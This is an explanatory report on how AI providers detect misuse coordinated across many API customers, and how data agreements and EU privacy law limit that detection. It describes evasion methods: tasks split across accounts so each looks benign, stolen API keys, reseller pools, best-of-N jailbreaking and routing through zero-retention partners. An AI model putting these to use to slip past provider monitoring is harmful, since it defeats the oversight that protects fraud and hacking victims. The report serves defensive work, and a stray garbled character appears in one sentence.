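# Detecting coordinated misuse across many API customers without violating their data agreements

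## What is coordinated misuse, and what can an AI provider see?

Coordinated misuse of an AI model is prohibited activity that one person or group carries out through several accounts, companies or AI services at once. Fraud, hacking, spam and political manipulation can all take this form. Spreading the work makes it harder to notice, because most automated safety checks examine one conversation at a time, and each piece of a well-divided job can pass for ordinary office work. Someone has to compare the pieces to see the whole job, but they often belong to different businesses, and the AI provider has usually promised to keep each business's data private.

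In an invented example, a gang wants to trick bookkeepers at small firms into paying false invoices. It opens three accounts at Quillmark, which sells a chat-based writing assistant, and two at Deskhand, which sells a chat-based help tool for small businesses. Using separate Quillmark accounts, one member asks for a polite reminder about an overdue bill, another asks for the same reminder in Polish, and a third asks which job titles usually approve payments at a building firm. On Deskhand, one member asks how to build a web form that takes bank details, and another asks for a friendly phone script for a supplier that has just changed banks. A real bookkeeper might send any one of these requests. The fraud is visible only when the requests are seen together, because the same made-up supplier runs through them.

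Quillmark and Deskhand rent the model from the same provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. They are the provider's API customers, meaning organisations that call the model from their own software, through an application programming interface (API), under a commercial agreement. The gang members are end users, the people or programs using an API customer's product, and the provider often doesn't know who they are. None of the gang's five accounts is with the provider, whose only account holders in this example are Quillmark and Deskhand, both of them honest.

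### The path of one request

The Polish reminder starts on Quillmark's website. Quillmark has the sender's email address, payment card details, laptop's network address and earlier conversations. Its server adds Quillmark's standing instructions for the model and the secret key that identifies Quillmark to the provider, then sends the request to the provider. The provider runs the text through classifiers (models trained to spot prohibited content), runs the main model and returns the translation to Quillmark, which shows it to the gang member.

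The provider receives much less information. The request normally comes from Quillmark's server, uses Quillmark's key and is billed to Quillmark. The provider has the full text while it processes the request, but the request doesn't have to include anything that identifies the person who typed it.

API customers can partly solve this problem by attaching to each request a stable label for one end user, which OpenAI calls a "safety identifier". OpenAI recommends these labels but doesn't require them, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools*, a help page for customers, also makes them optional. Both companies advise hashing the label, which means running the user's email address or user number through a one-way function that always turns it into the same scrambled string. The provider can then tell that two requests a week apart came from the same Quillmark user, and can block that user alone.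 If a customer sends no labels, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to some models over suspicious cybersecurity activity in its traffic.

The label may not link one person's accounts. Quillmark might hash email addresses while Deskhand hashes internal customer numbers, so the provider would see a man who uses both products as two unrelated strings. He can also sign up again at Quillmark with a new address, and OpenAI leaves it to the customer to stop a blocked user from doing so. Anthropic advises customers to store an ID with each call so that they can find the offending text in their own systems. The two API customers therefore hold most of the evidence about who the gang members are, and neither can see what happens at the other.

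A request may also pass through another company's gateway, a service that sends each request to whichever model the customer has chosen. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that forwards the end user's label to the provider serving the request, and keeps the label unchanged if the request falls back to another provider. Two providers could then hold the same label for the same person, but they wouldn't know it without comparing records.

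Amazon, Microsoft and Google also resell other companies' models through their clouds, and what the model's maker sees depends on the arrangement:

- When Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, it does not make prompts and outputs available to OpenAI.
- On Bedrock, Amazon's model platform, retained inputs and outputs stay with AWS, the company's cloud division. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* rules out sharing them with outside model makers. If AWS suspects a violation, it writes to the email address on the customer's AWS account.
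- Claude, Anthropic's model family, reaches customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform by a different route. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service itself, on Microsoft's machines or its own. Customers meanwhile sign in and track their usage through Microsoft, so the text is with one company and the login records are with another.
- For the most capable outside models on Google's cloud, both Google and the model's maker run automated tools over the logs, as Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains.

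### Content, metadata and derived signals

A request can leave three kinds of record. Customer content is the prompt and the output, which here are the reminder and its Polish version. Metadata is information about use that contains none of that text, such as the time, traffic volume, network address and billing details. A derived signal is something the provider computes from the content, such as a risk score, a category label like "phishing", or an embedding, which is a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Google Cloud may create another kind of derived signal, "anonymized shingles", from the traffic of one of its own advanced models. In computing, shingles are short overlapping runs of words or characters, and two texts that share many of them are probably near copies.

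Not all companies use these words the same way. OpenAI counts classifier outputs as "metadata derived from that customer content" and uses "system data" for account, billing and usage records that contain no content. A customer who is told that a provider keeps "only metadata" should ask which kind, because the term could cover a timestamp or a risk score computed from a confidential letter. Derived signals also differ in how much they reveal. A fraud score of 0.1 reveals almost nothing about the gang's reminder. An embedding reveals its rough topic, and shingles would show whether somebody at Deskhand had pasted in the same paragraph. The signals that are best at matching two texts tend to disclose the most about them.

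Providers keep much of this in an abuse-monitoring log, a record of traffic that they use to look for violations of their rules. OpenAI's logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs, by default for up to 30 days. An entry for the Polish reminder might consist of the time, Quillmark's organisation number, a hashed user label, the text in both languages and the fraud score of 0.1. OpenAI distinguishes the log from "application state", the data a feature stores in order to work, such as the history of a conversation the user may want to resume. Some customers have zero data retention, which means that, with stated exceptions, the provider does not store content after processing a request, so the log lacks the text.

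Providers also differ in what they log, and for coordinated misuse this may matter more than how long they keep it. For its ordinary models, Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts after a classifier detects suspicious activity. AWS keeps only classifier-flagged traffic for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but it keeps all traffic by default for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models. Each of the gang's requests would score low, so a log of only flagged requests might contain none of them, in which case no later analysis could link them.

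### Consumer accounts and enterprise accounts

If the gang had opened five ChatGPT accounts instead, it would have dealt with OpenAI directly. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists what the company collects from people who sign up with it: name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, IP address, device identifiers and prompts. OpenAI also receives information from security and safety partners to help prevent fraud and abuse. If the five accounts shared a card and a laptop, its investigators would have several indicators, meaning specific items that point to an actor or a campaign. An indicator can be an email address, a payment card, a file's hash or a reused prompt template.

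The same policy does not cover content that OpenAI processes on behalf of API customers, which falls under its agreements with those customers. Similarly, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to Anthropic's workplace product or to API use, including through Amazon Bedrock.

An enterprise workspace, where a company buys the provider's own chat product for its staff, falls between the two. Employees sign in directly, so the provider has a profile for each of them and can tell them apart, which it often cannot do with Quillmark's users. The employer's administrators may also be able to read what employees write.

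It is also harder to know whom to suspect on an API account. The holder of a consumer account is normally the person typing, but an API account usually belongs to an honest business with many users, and closing it punishes all of them. Honest API traffic can also look coordinated. Every request from Quillmark begins with the same standing instructions, so a crude search for accounts with similar prompts would find thousands of unrelated people who use the same writing software.

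### Four patterns

In the simplest pattern, one actor holds many accounts with the same provider or inside the same product, and either repeats one task across them or divides a larger task among them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines the divided form for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. The attacker splits one harmful objective into subtasks and runs them in separate contexts under different user accounts, so that each transcript looks benign and only the aggregate is harmful. An actor may repeat a task to test the provider's defences. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Repetition can also produce volume,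 as with spam. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which introduced a tool for grouping conversations by theme, already used the phrase "coordinated misuse" for patterns that are not visible in individual conversations.

The invoice gang runs its campaign through several customers' products. Quillmark sees three users who seem harmless, and Deskhand sees two more. If both companies buy directly from the provider, only the provider handles all five requests, but it knows the least about the people who sent them.

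Stolen credentials let a gang send requests through an honest customer's account. Suppose the gang obtains the secret key of a firm that makes software for dentists. The firm is then billed for the gang's requests, so the billing details are genuine but identify the wrong people. A change in the traffic may reveal the theft, such as requests for invoice reminders in Polish from a company whose users normally ask about appointments. If the gang has keys from a dozen firms, it can spread its requests among them so that the change at each firm is small.

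Finally, an actor may use several providers. The gang might write its letters with one company's model, build the web form with another's, and do whatever both refuse on a model it runs on its own machines, where no provider is watching. Real operations can mix these arrangements, such as by using stolen keys at two providers alongside a few consumer accounts.

### Two boundaries

Connecting the five requests takes two steps. The first is pooling, which means bringing together records or signals from separate customers or companies for joint analysis. The second is linkage, which means inferring from the pooled records or signals that activity under different accounts comes from the same actor or campaign. This inference can be wrong, since two honest firms may both be chasing the same real supplier.

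Pooling may cross a boundary between customers of the same provider. To match Quillmark's traffic with Deskhand's, the provider has to use one business's data in a search that also covers another's, quite possibly a competitor's. The provider doesn't have to share anything with outsiders to do this, but its systems may be designed to keep customers' data apart. For example, when Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for human review in its Azure service, it separates them logically by customer resource, and each request carries the ID of the resource it came from.

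The other boundary lies between providers. No single company has all the records, so connecting them requires at least one company to share something, whether a full transcript, a card number or a yes-or-no answer to a narrow question. Cloud resale can create this boundary even between customers of the same model. If Quillmark bought access directly from OpenAI and Deskhand bought the same model through Azure, different companies would hold the records of the two halves of the fraud.

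Providers agree that they need to look at more than one request at a time. Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies extra safeguards for its most capable models by arguing that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same argument and lists actors who "coordinate across accounts" among the risks. The two companies differ on what customers should have to give up for this detection, a难split that Axios put in the headline of *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026). Both need to recognise when scattered activity belongs to one operation without reading, keeping or sharing data in ways they have promised not to.

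## Which real campaigns were spread over many accounts, and what gave them away?

AI companies have described real campaigns in security reports and court filings. The largest were attempts to copy a model.

### Copying a model

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Together they had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of those exchanges, and DeepSeek only about 150,000.

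DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic at coordinated times and in identical patterns, and they shared payment methods. Anthropic took this as a sign that one workload ran across all of them, and used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on, and compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

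The prompts were also evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any consultancy might send that, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Payment records could link the accounts, but only the prompts could show that somebody was collecting training data. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the payment records or the prompts first.

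In a letter to two US senators, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, for a later, larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported on the letter for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The two counts cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

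Dividing the published totals by the number of accounts shows how little a single account may reveal. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is a lot for one person. In its later traffic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also develops AI models, averaged about 13. A limit on daily use would have missed a typical Moonshot or Xiaomi account, though some may have been far busier than others.

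Moonshot's 300,000 requests came from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded their prompts to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Investigating a coordinated campaign can therefore mean reading the data of people who took no part in it. One customer, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, had typed in internal code and working passwords for several businesses, with no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive them. Anthropic later described the session in a public report.

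Anthropic made all these attributions itself. It competes with the companies it names, and it cites the copying as a reason for strict export controls on advanced chips. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment.

### Working through stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images on its Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and had built a service that let other people use them. The users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

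Microsoft sued in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four members, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It reports that after the court unsealed the case, suspected members began emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email mentioned a proxy (a server that passes on other people's requests) with over 3,500 users. These tips added detail, but they came months after the images had exposed the group.

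Three of the users Microsoft traced had used the stolen access without, as far as it could tell, making anything that broke its rules, so a filter that checked only content would not have stopped them. The group also sent different customers' keys through the same proxy software, so network records might have connected those customers' accounts without anyone looking at an image. But Microsoft's investigation started from the prohibited content.

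Criminals who steal data for ransom have used AI keys in a similar way. Anthropic describes several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. They breached one software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its business customers. In several break-ins they also stole the victims' AI keys. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

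Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there were in total or what first alerted it to the group. It treats the clusters as one operation because their approaches and aims matched, although they seemed to have separate tools and ways of working. Billing details could not have shown this match, and those for the stolen key would have pointed to a victim. An investigator had to see what attackers in more than one cluster were asking Claude to do.

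A single person can also work this way. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking, politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and related organisations. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had got inside at least 14 of them.

There is less public evidence about how government spies divide their work across accounts. Anthropic links one espionage operation, which targeted more than 20 organisations, to a known Russian group, but doesn't say how many accounts it used. A group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted about fifty organisations and ran several lines of work in parallel with shared tools and infrastructure. That suggests more than one account, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or how it found them.

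### Propaganda and fake dates

One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The stories supported the Awami League, the party that lost power in the country's 2024 uprising, and were meant for livestreams aimed at villagers with limited literacy. The operator's program requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three stories and 15 picture descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, which is three or four per account on average.

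Anthropic found the accounts in an internal investigation and has since built detectors based on the operation's patterns of behavior. The batch format is a useful signal because it stays the same when the stories change. One person ran all 29 accounts, so payment or network records might have connected them too, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

Operators sometimes describe their own work to the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports that revealed how they thought about their own security. They also asked for code to manage logins on several social media platforms. Investigators could learn more about how the operation worked from these requests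 than from any card number or network address.

Matching content can also suggest a connection that isn't there, because people often copy pictures from one another. One account on X had posted a cartoon made with ChatGPT as well as pictures that an earlier Chinese operation had shared. This strengthened OpenAI's suspicion that the two operations were connected, but OpenAI judged it too little to prove a connection.

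Some evidence comes from outside the provider. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which had been researching Russian influence there. In another case, about 70 fake news websites seemed unrelated until they published almost identical articles within three minutes. The articles were on the public web, where anyone could compare them. A French advertising agency was running all the sites, and it used only one account on Claude.

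In April 2026 Anthropic found a China-based studio running more than 20 dating apps, on which some 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio had advertised the service as fully human. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for it, and each conversation looked like ordinary role play, which other companies offer openly. Comparing individual chats would therefore not have been enough to recognise the deception; an investigator also had to know what the apps promised their users. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, so some of the evidence may have been in its programming sessions.

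Most of the studio's accounts belonged to proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often shut down such accounts. Those checks could have closed these accounts without anyone discovering that 25,000 people were being deceived.

The studio also used other providers' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to make profile pictures. Anthropic told those providers what it had found about the dating apps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator that also used more than one AI model.

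### Buying access from a reseller

Several of these campaigns reached Claude through resellers, which collect accounts or keys and sell access to them. Okta, which sells login and sign-up software, looked into the trade in July 2026. It found discounts of 70 to 90 percent and more than half a dozen services advertising on underground forums and messaging apps. One, called Poison Claude, charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price and said on its website that it used accounts with free credit from Amazon's cloud.

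Poison Claude's owners had also left a status page open to the public, which showed 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service, Ecomagent, had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta exposed both services using adverts and configuration mistakes, without seeing any customer's prompts. It reported its findings to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Cloudflare, which was shielding Poison Claude's site. Okta has a commercial interest in the subject because it recommends its own products as a remedy, but the advertised prices and user counts came from the sellers themselves.

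Resale makes accounts much harder to link because an account no longer represents one person or purpose. Poison Claude sends each request to an account in its pool without showing the buyer which one, so the same account may carry requests from strangers. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that carried both model-copying requests and other customers' requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared payment card may therefore lead investigators only to the reseller.

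Investigators can find the users behind a reseller by starting with a single alarming request. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application named a military research institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

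In another case of virus research, Anthropic relied more on metadata, tracing an account's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

Mass registration can be visible before anyone types a prompt. Okta examined sign-ups at a company that offers free trials of an AI video tool and found over 105,000 automated attempts to register from only 251 network addresses, an average of more than 400 per address.

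### Which signals were enough?

Metadata alone could probably have exposed the fake registrations and connected DeepSeek's accounts. Investigators needed content from several accounts to recognise the ShinyHunters clusters as one operation and to establish that the Chinese AI developers were copying Claude. Content from one account was enough to start the investigations of Storm-2139 and the virus-research platform. The table compares the main cases, and its last column is a judgement because companies rarely publish the order in which they found things.

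| Campaign | Published size | Who found it | What gave it away | Would metadata have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported February 2026 | About 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges | Anthropic, with some confirmation from other companies | Shared payments, timing, network addresses and repetitive prompts | Probably, to connect accounts; no, to establish their purpose |
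| Storm-2139, found July 2024 | Several customers' keys and thousands of images | Microsoft | Prohibited images made with customers' keys | Possibly, through the shared proxy |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, reported September 2026 | No account total; about 200 organisations' data taken in one breach | Anthropic | First signal unpublished; similar methods and aims connected the clusters | Probably not |
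| Fake news in Bangladesh, reported September 2026 | 29 accounts and at least 300 stories | Anthropic | An internal investigation; the batches had a fixed format | Possibly, because one person ran every account |
| Dating apps, April 2026 | No account total; 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 people contacted | Anthropic | First signal unpublished; most accounts belonged to proxy networks | Probably, to close accounts; no, to discover the deception |
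| Virus-research platform, May 2026 | No account total; dozens of researchers | Anthropic | One blocked grant application | Probably not |
| Poison Claude, July 2026 | 881 users | Okta | Public adverts and an open status page | Okta needed no provider records |

### The cases nobody published

The table includes only campaigns that somebody caught and chose to write about. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A group whose accounts had no card, address or habit in common might never have been reported, so these cases probably make shared details look more reliable than they are. Companies also have a reason not to disclose signals that still work. We can't tell from the table how often a signal that exposed a real campaign fails in other cases.

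Totals of banned accounts don't supply the missing information. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Misuse may have grown that fast, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding fake accounts, or resellers may have opened more of them to replace those they lost.

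Appeals are weak evidence of how many of the bans were mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of the number of appeals. An honest user may have opened another account or gone to a competitor instead of appealing, and a reseller with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. The ban totals also count accounts rather than the people behind them, so banning one network of 20,000 accounts adds as much as banning 20,000 unconnected people.

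## What do customer agreements and privacy law allow a provider to compare?

Suppose the provider behind Quillmark and Deskhand has caught one request from the invoice gang and wants to search both companies' traffic for the same made-up supplier. It needs permission to store the text, to use it for security, and to combine it with another customer's text. A customer can grant some of these permissions and refuse others, though people often treat all three as one question about "data retention". Quillmark might accept 30 days of logs and a security scan of its own traffic but object to the provider matching that traffic against Deskhand's. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) refuses storage but may still allow the scan.

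### Storing and reading content

Most providers that store prompts and outputs keep them for about a month. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a 30-day limit for API content, but allows two years for conversations that its classifiers flag and seven years for the classifiers' scores. Google keeps every prompt and output on its Gemini API for developers, which is separate from Gemini on Google Cloud, for 55 days, according to *Abuse monitoring*. Microsoft's main privacy documentation for Azure gives no number of days. The usual figure of 30 days comes from a Microsoft employee's reply on a help forum, Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*.

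On Bedrock, customers choose a retention setting, and AWS refuses requests to any model that needs more retention than the setting allows. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a company can also lock the setting so that nobody on its staff can loosen it.

The dates in the table show when each set of terms applied or last changed.

| Service and date | Content kept by default | Who may review it | Permitted purpose | Route to less monitoring | Main exceptions |
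|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API (November 23, 2026) | Up to 30 days | OpenAI's automated systems and, by implication, its staff | Enforcing its rules and agreements; reducing harmful use | Apply to OpenAI for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | Suspected child abuse images; Safety Retention; features that need storage |
| Anthropic API (June 2026; ZDR terms December 4, 2026) | Up to 30 days | Anthropic | Providing the service; enforcing its usage policy | Ask Anthropic for ZDR, one organisation at a time | Flagged content, up to two years; Covered Models; legal duties |
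| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models (November 23, 2026) | Prompts behind suspicious activity only, up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees | Checking for policy violations | Negotiate a master agreement | Some search and map features store data separately |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) (November 23, 2026) | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Automated systems; Google staff for flagged prompts under the online terms | Safe use and compliance with the agreement | A master agreement removes staff review | The logs remain |
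| Google Cloud, most capable outside models (November 23, 2026) | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Automated tools of Google and the model's maker; Google staff | Monitoring for abuse | Ask for ZDR, which the model's maker must approve | Some models have no ZDR option |
| Google Gemini API (February 2026) | 55 days | Authorised Google employees, for flagged content | Policy enforcement | None listed | None listed |
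| Microsoft Azure (October 3, 2025; retention figure February 24, 2025) | Up to 30 days | AI models first, then authorised Microsoft employees | Detecting violations of its code of conduct and product terms | Apply for modified abuse monitoring | Automated review continues |
| AWS Bedrock (November 4, 2026; settings October 23, 2026) | Nothing for most models; up to 30 days for flagged traffic to most OpenAI models and all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS staff, where the model's maker requires it | Abuse detection | Set retention to "none", or seek approval for models that require it | Suspected child abuse images |

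Google logs suspicious prompts from customers who accepted Google Cloud's online terms, but by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement. It could therefore hold very different records for two businesses that use the same model.

The terms also change quickly, and companies' accounts of the same service can conflict. In August 2026, Google offered customers a way to opt out of abuse logging, but in November it no longer listed that option. On November 23, Google Cloud still required customers of Claude Fable 5 to share retained data with Anthropic. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* stated on December 4 that the retained data stays within Google's environment. If that is right, Anthropic probably can't match those prompts against traffic from customers who buy Claude directly.

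### What zero data retention leaves in place

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider still receives every prompt in full and can run classifiers on it before discarding it. Microsoft's nearest equivalent, modified abuse monitoring, ends storage and human review, but automated systems may still check prompts and outputs as they pass through. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

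Providers can also keep some classifier results under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results to enforce its rules. OpenAI excludes customer content from the abuse log but doesn't promise to remove classifier outputs. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud still records billing data, response times and token counts, which measure the amount of text, for ZDR projects that use OpenAI's models. A provider could use records like these to notice that Quillmark's traffic doubled on Tuesday, but not to find the made-up supplier's name.

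Anthropic can also keep the text itself for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a conversation, even when the customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. That helps with openly dangerous requests, but probably not with the gang's reminders.

Suspected child sexual abuse images have their own exception. OpenAI scans images and files as they arrive and keeps suspect images for manual review under every arrangement it offers. AWS may store and review suspect images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. US law requires online providers to report this material when they learn of it, but not to search for it.

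A customer with ZDR can still have data stored if it uses a feature that needs storage. Anthropic's batch service, which handles large jobs in the background, keeps data for 29 days, and Anthropic doesn't generally block such features under its older form of ZDR. Companies also define ZDR differently. Google Cloud says its logs for Gemini 4 Argon meet ZDR standards for customers with master agreements, because the logs are stored in the customer's environment and Google's staff can't review them. The logs still keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

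OpenAI also offers a less restrictive arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring. It keeps customer content out of the abuse log, apart from rare images and files, as ZDR does, but still lets features store data for the customer's own use, such as a saved conversation. OpenAI must approve a customer for either arrangement, and the customer then becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's rules. This is a poor substitute for OpenAI's own monitoring when misuse is coordinated across customers, because a customer such as Quillmark can police only its own users.

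OpenAI can withdraw part of this protection, under what it calls Safety Retention, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing, and may then declare particular models ineligible for Zero Data Retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring for that customer. It may keep whatever its classifiers flag on those models, and staff may read it, but the customer's other traffic is handled as before. This could expose a dangerous user of an honest customer's product, but if the customer itself took part in the misuse, the notice would warn it. OpenAI can instead move a customer to Private Safety Processing, which uses encrypted logs that only automated systems check.

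### Combining one customer's data with another's

The data processing agreement is the most important contract for pooling customers' data. It governs what a supplier may do with the personal data it handles for a business. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, OpenAI may use that data only to deliver its services and only on the customer's instructions. Where California's privacy act applies, OpenAI also agrees not to combine the data with personal data from anyone else, unless the customer directs it to do so for a purpose the act permits or the act otherwise allows the combination.

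Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (effective February 24, 2025) has a broader version of the same rule. Anthropic agrees not to combine any customer's personal data with another's, "except as otherwise permitted by Applicable Data Protection Laws". The addendum also lists maintaining the "security, and integrity" of Anthropic's services as part of the processing, and lets Anthropic keep data after a contract ends if it needs the data to combat harmful use. So Anthropic has fairly clear permission to store some content and use it for security, but whether it can combine customers' personal data depends on the law.

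Both clauses cover only personal data. The gang's web form for bank details might contain no personal data, and then the clauses wouldn't prevent a provider from comparing it with Deskhand's traffic. General promises of confidentiality might still prevent the comparison. A provider would also often have to examine the text to find out whether it contained somebody's name.

Customers who use outside models that Google designates as "Advanced AI" accept a clause that mentions pooling data more directly. Under terms in force in July 2026, Google otherwise agrees not to store prompts outside a customer's account for longer than it needs to produce an answer, unless the customer permits or instructs it to. By accepting Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on July 30, 2026, the customer instructs Google to keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and review them, "including the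 ability for Google to aggregate data for that purpose".

The purpose, however, is safe and compliant use "in relation to the Relevant Project", meaning the customer's own project on Google Cloud. Google could argue that it can't judge whether a project is part of a wider attack without looking at other projects. A customer could answer that it agreed only to the aggregation of its own records. Both readings seem possible, so a provider that wants to compare customers would do better to name other customers' data in the clause.

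Microsoft describes a narrower analysis. Its Azure system scores patterns in a customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether someone repeatedly tries to get around the filters. An honest company would probably score well even if one of its thousands of users belonged to a coordinated misuse group.

### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In these agreements, the API customer is normally the controller and the provider is the processor. Resale can change which company is the processor. Anthropic is the processor on its own API and on Microsoft's Foundry, but AWS is the processor on Bedrock, so any comparison involving a business on Bedrock would be up to AWS.

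Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specifically require them to compare customers' prompts. A provider therefore needs the customer's instruction to compare them. This is why Google's addendum describes its own safety rules as the customer's instruction, and why AWS tells customers that by choosing a certain setting they are "explicitly instructing us" to keep their data.

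Lawyers can argue over whether such an instruction is genuine when the customer must accept it or go without the model. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, allows a supplier to write the standard terms, but the customer must still decide whether to accept them and take responsibility for that decision.

A controller's instruction isn't enough by itself, because the controller can't authorise what it couldn't lawfully do. Purpose limitation bars a controller from using data for a purpose incompatible with the stated one for which it was collected. Under Article 6, compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the setting in which people gave the data, its sensitivity, the likely consequences for them, and safeguards such as encryption. Someone who writes to a shop about a refund might expect the shop to check for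 fraud, but would be less likely to expect a search that also covers letters to a bank.

The controller also needs a legal basis, and the usual choice for security work is "legitimate interests". The controller must identify a real interest of its own or of a third party, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the rights of the people in the data. Two of the GDPR's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding like the articles, support this choice. Processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud is a legitimate interest under Recital 47, as is processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security under Recital 49.

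Recital 49 fits Storm-2139's use of stolen keys well, because that was an attack on Microsoft's service, and Recital 47 fits the invoice gang. The fake news from Bangladesh was not fraud in the usual sense or a threat to anyone's network. A provider could still claim a legitimate interest in stopping it, but could not rely on either recital to support that claim.

If a processor decides its own purposes, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that processing. Becoming a controller doesn't let the provider override a customer's refusal. The provider would need its own legal basis, would normally have to inform the people concerned, and might already have breached its contract and Article 28. Fines for breaching the basic principles can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

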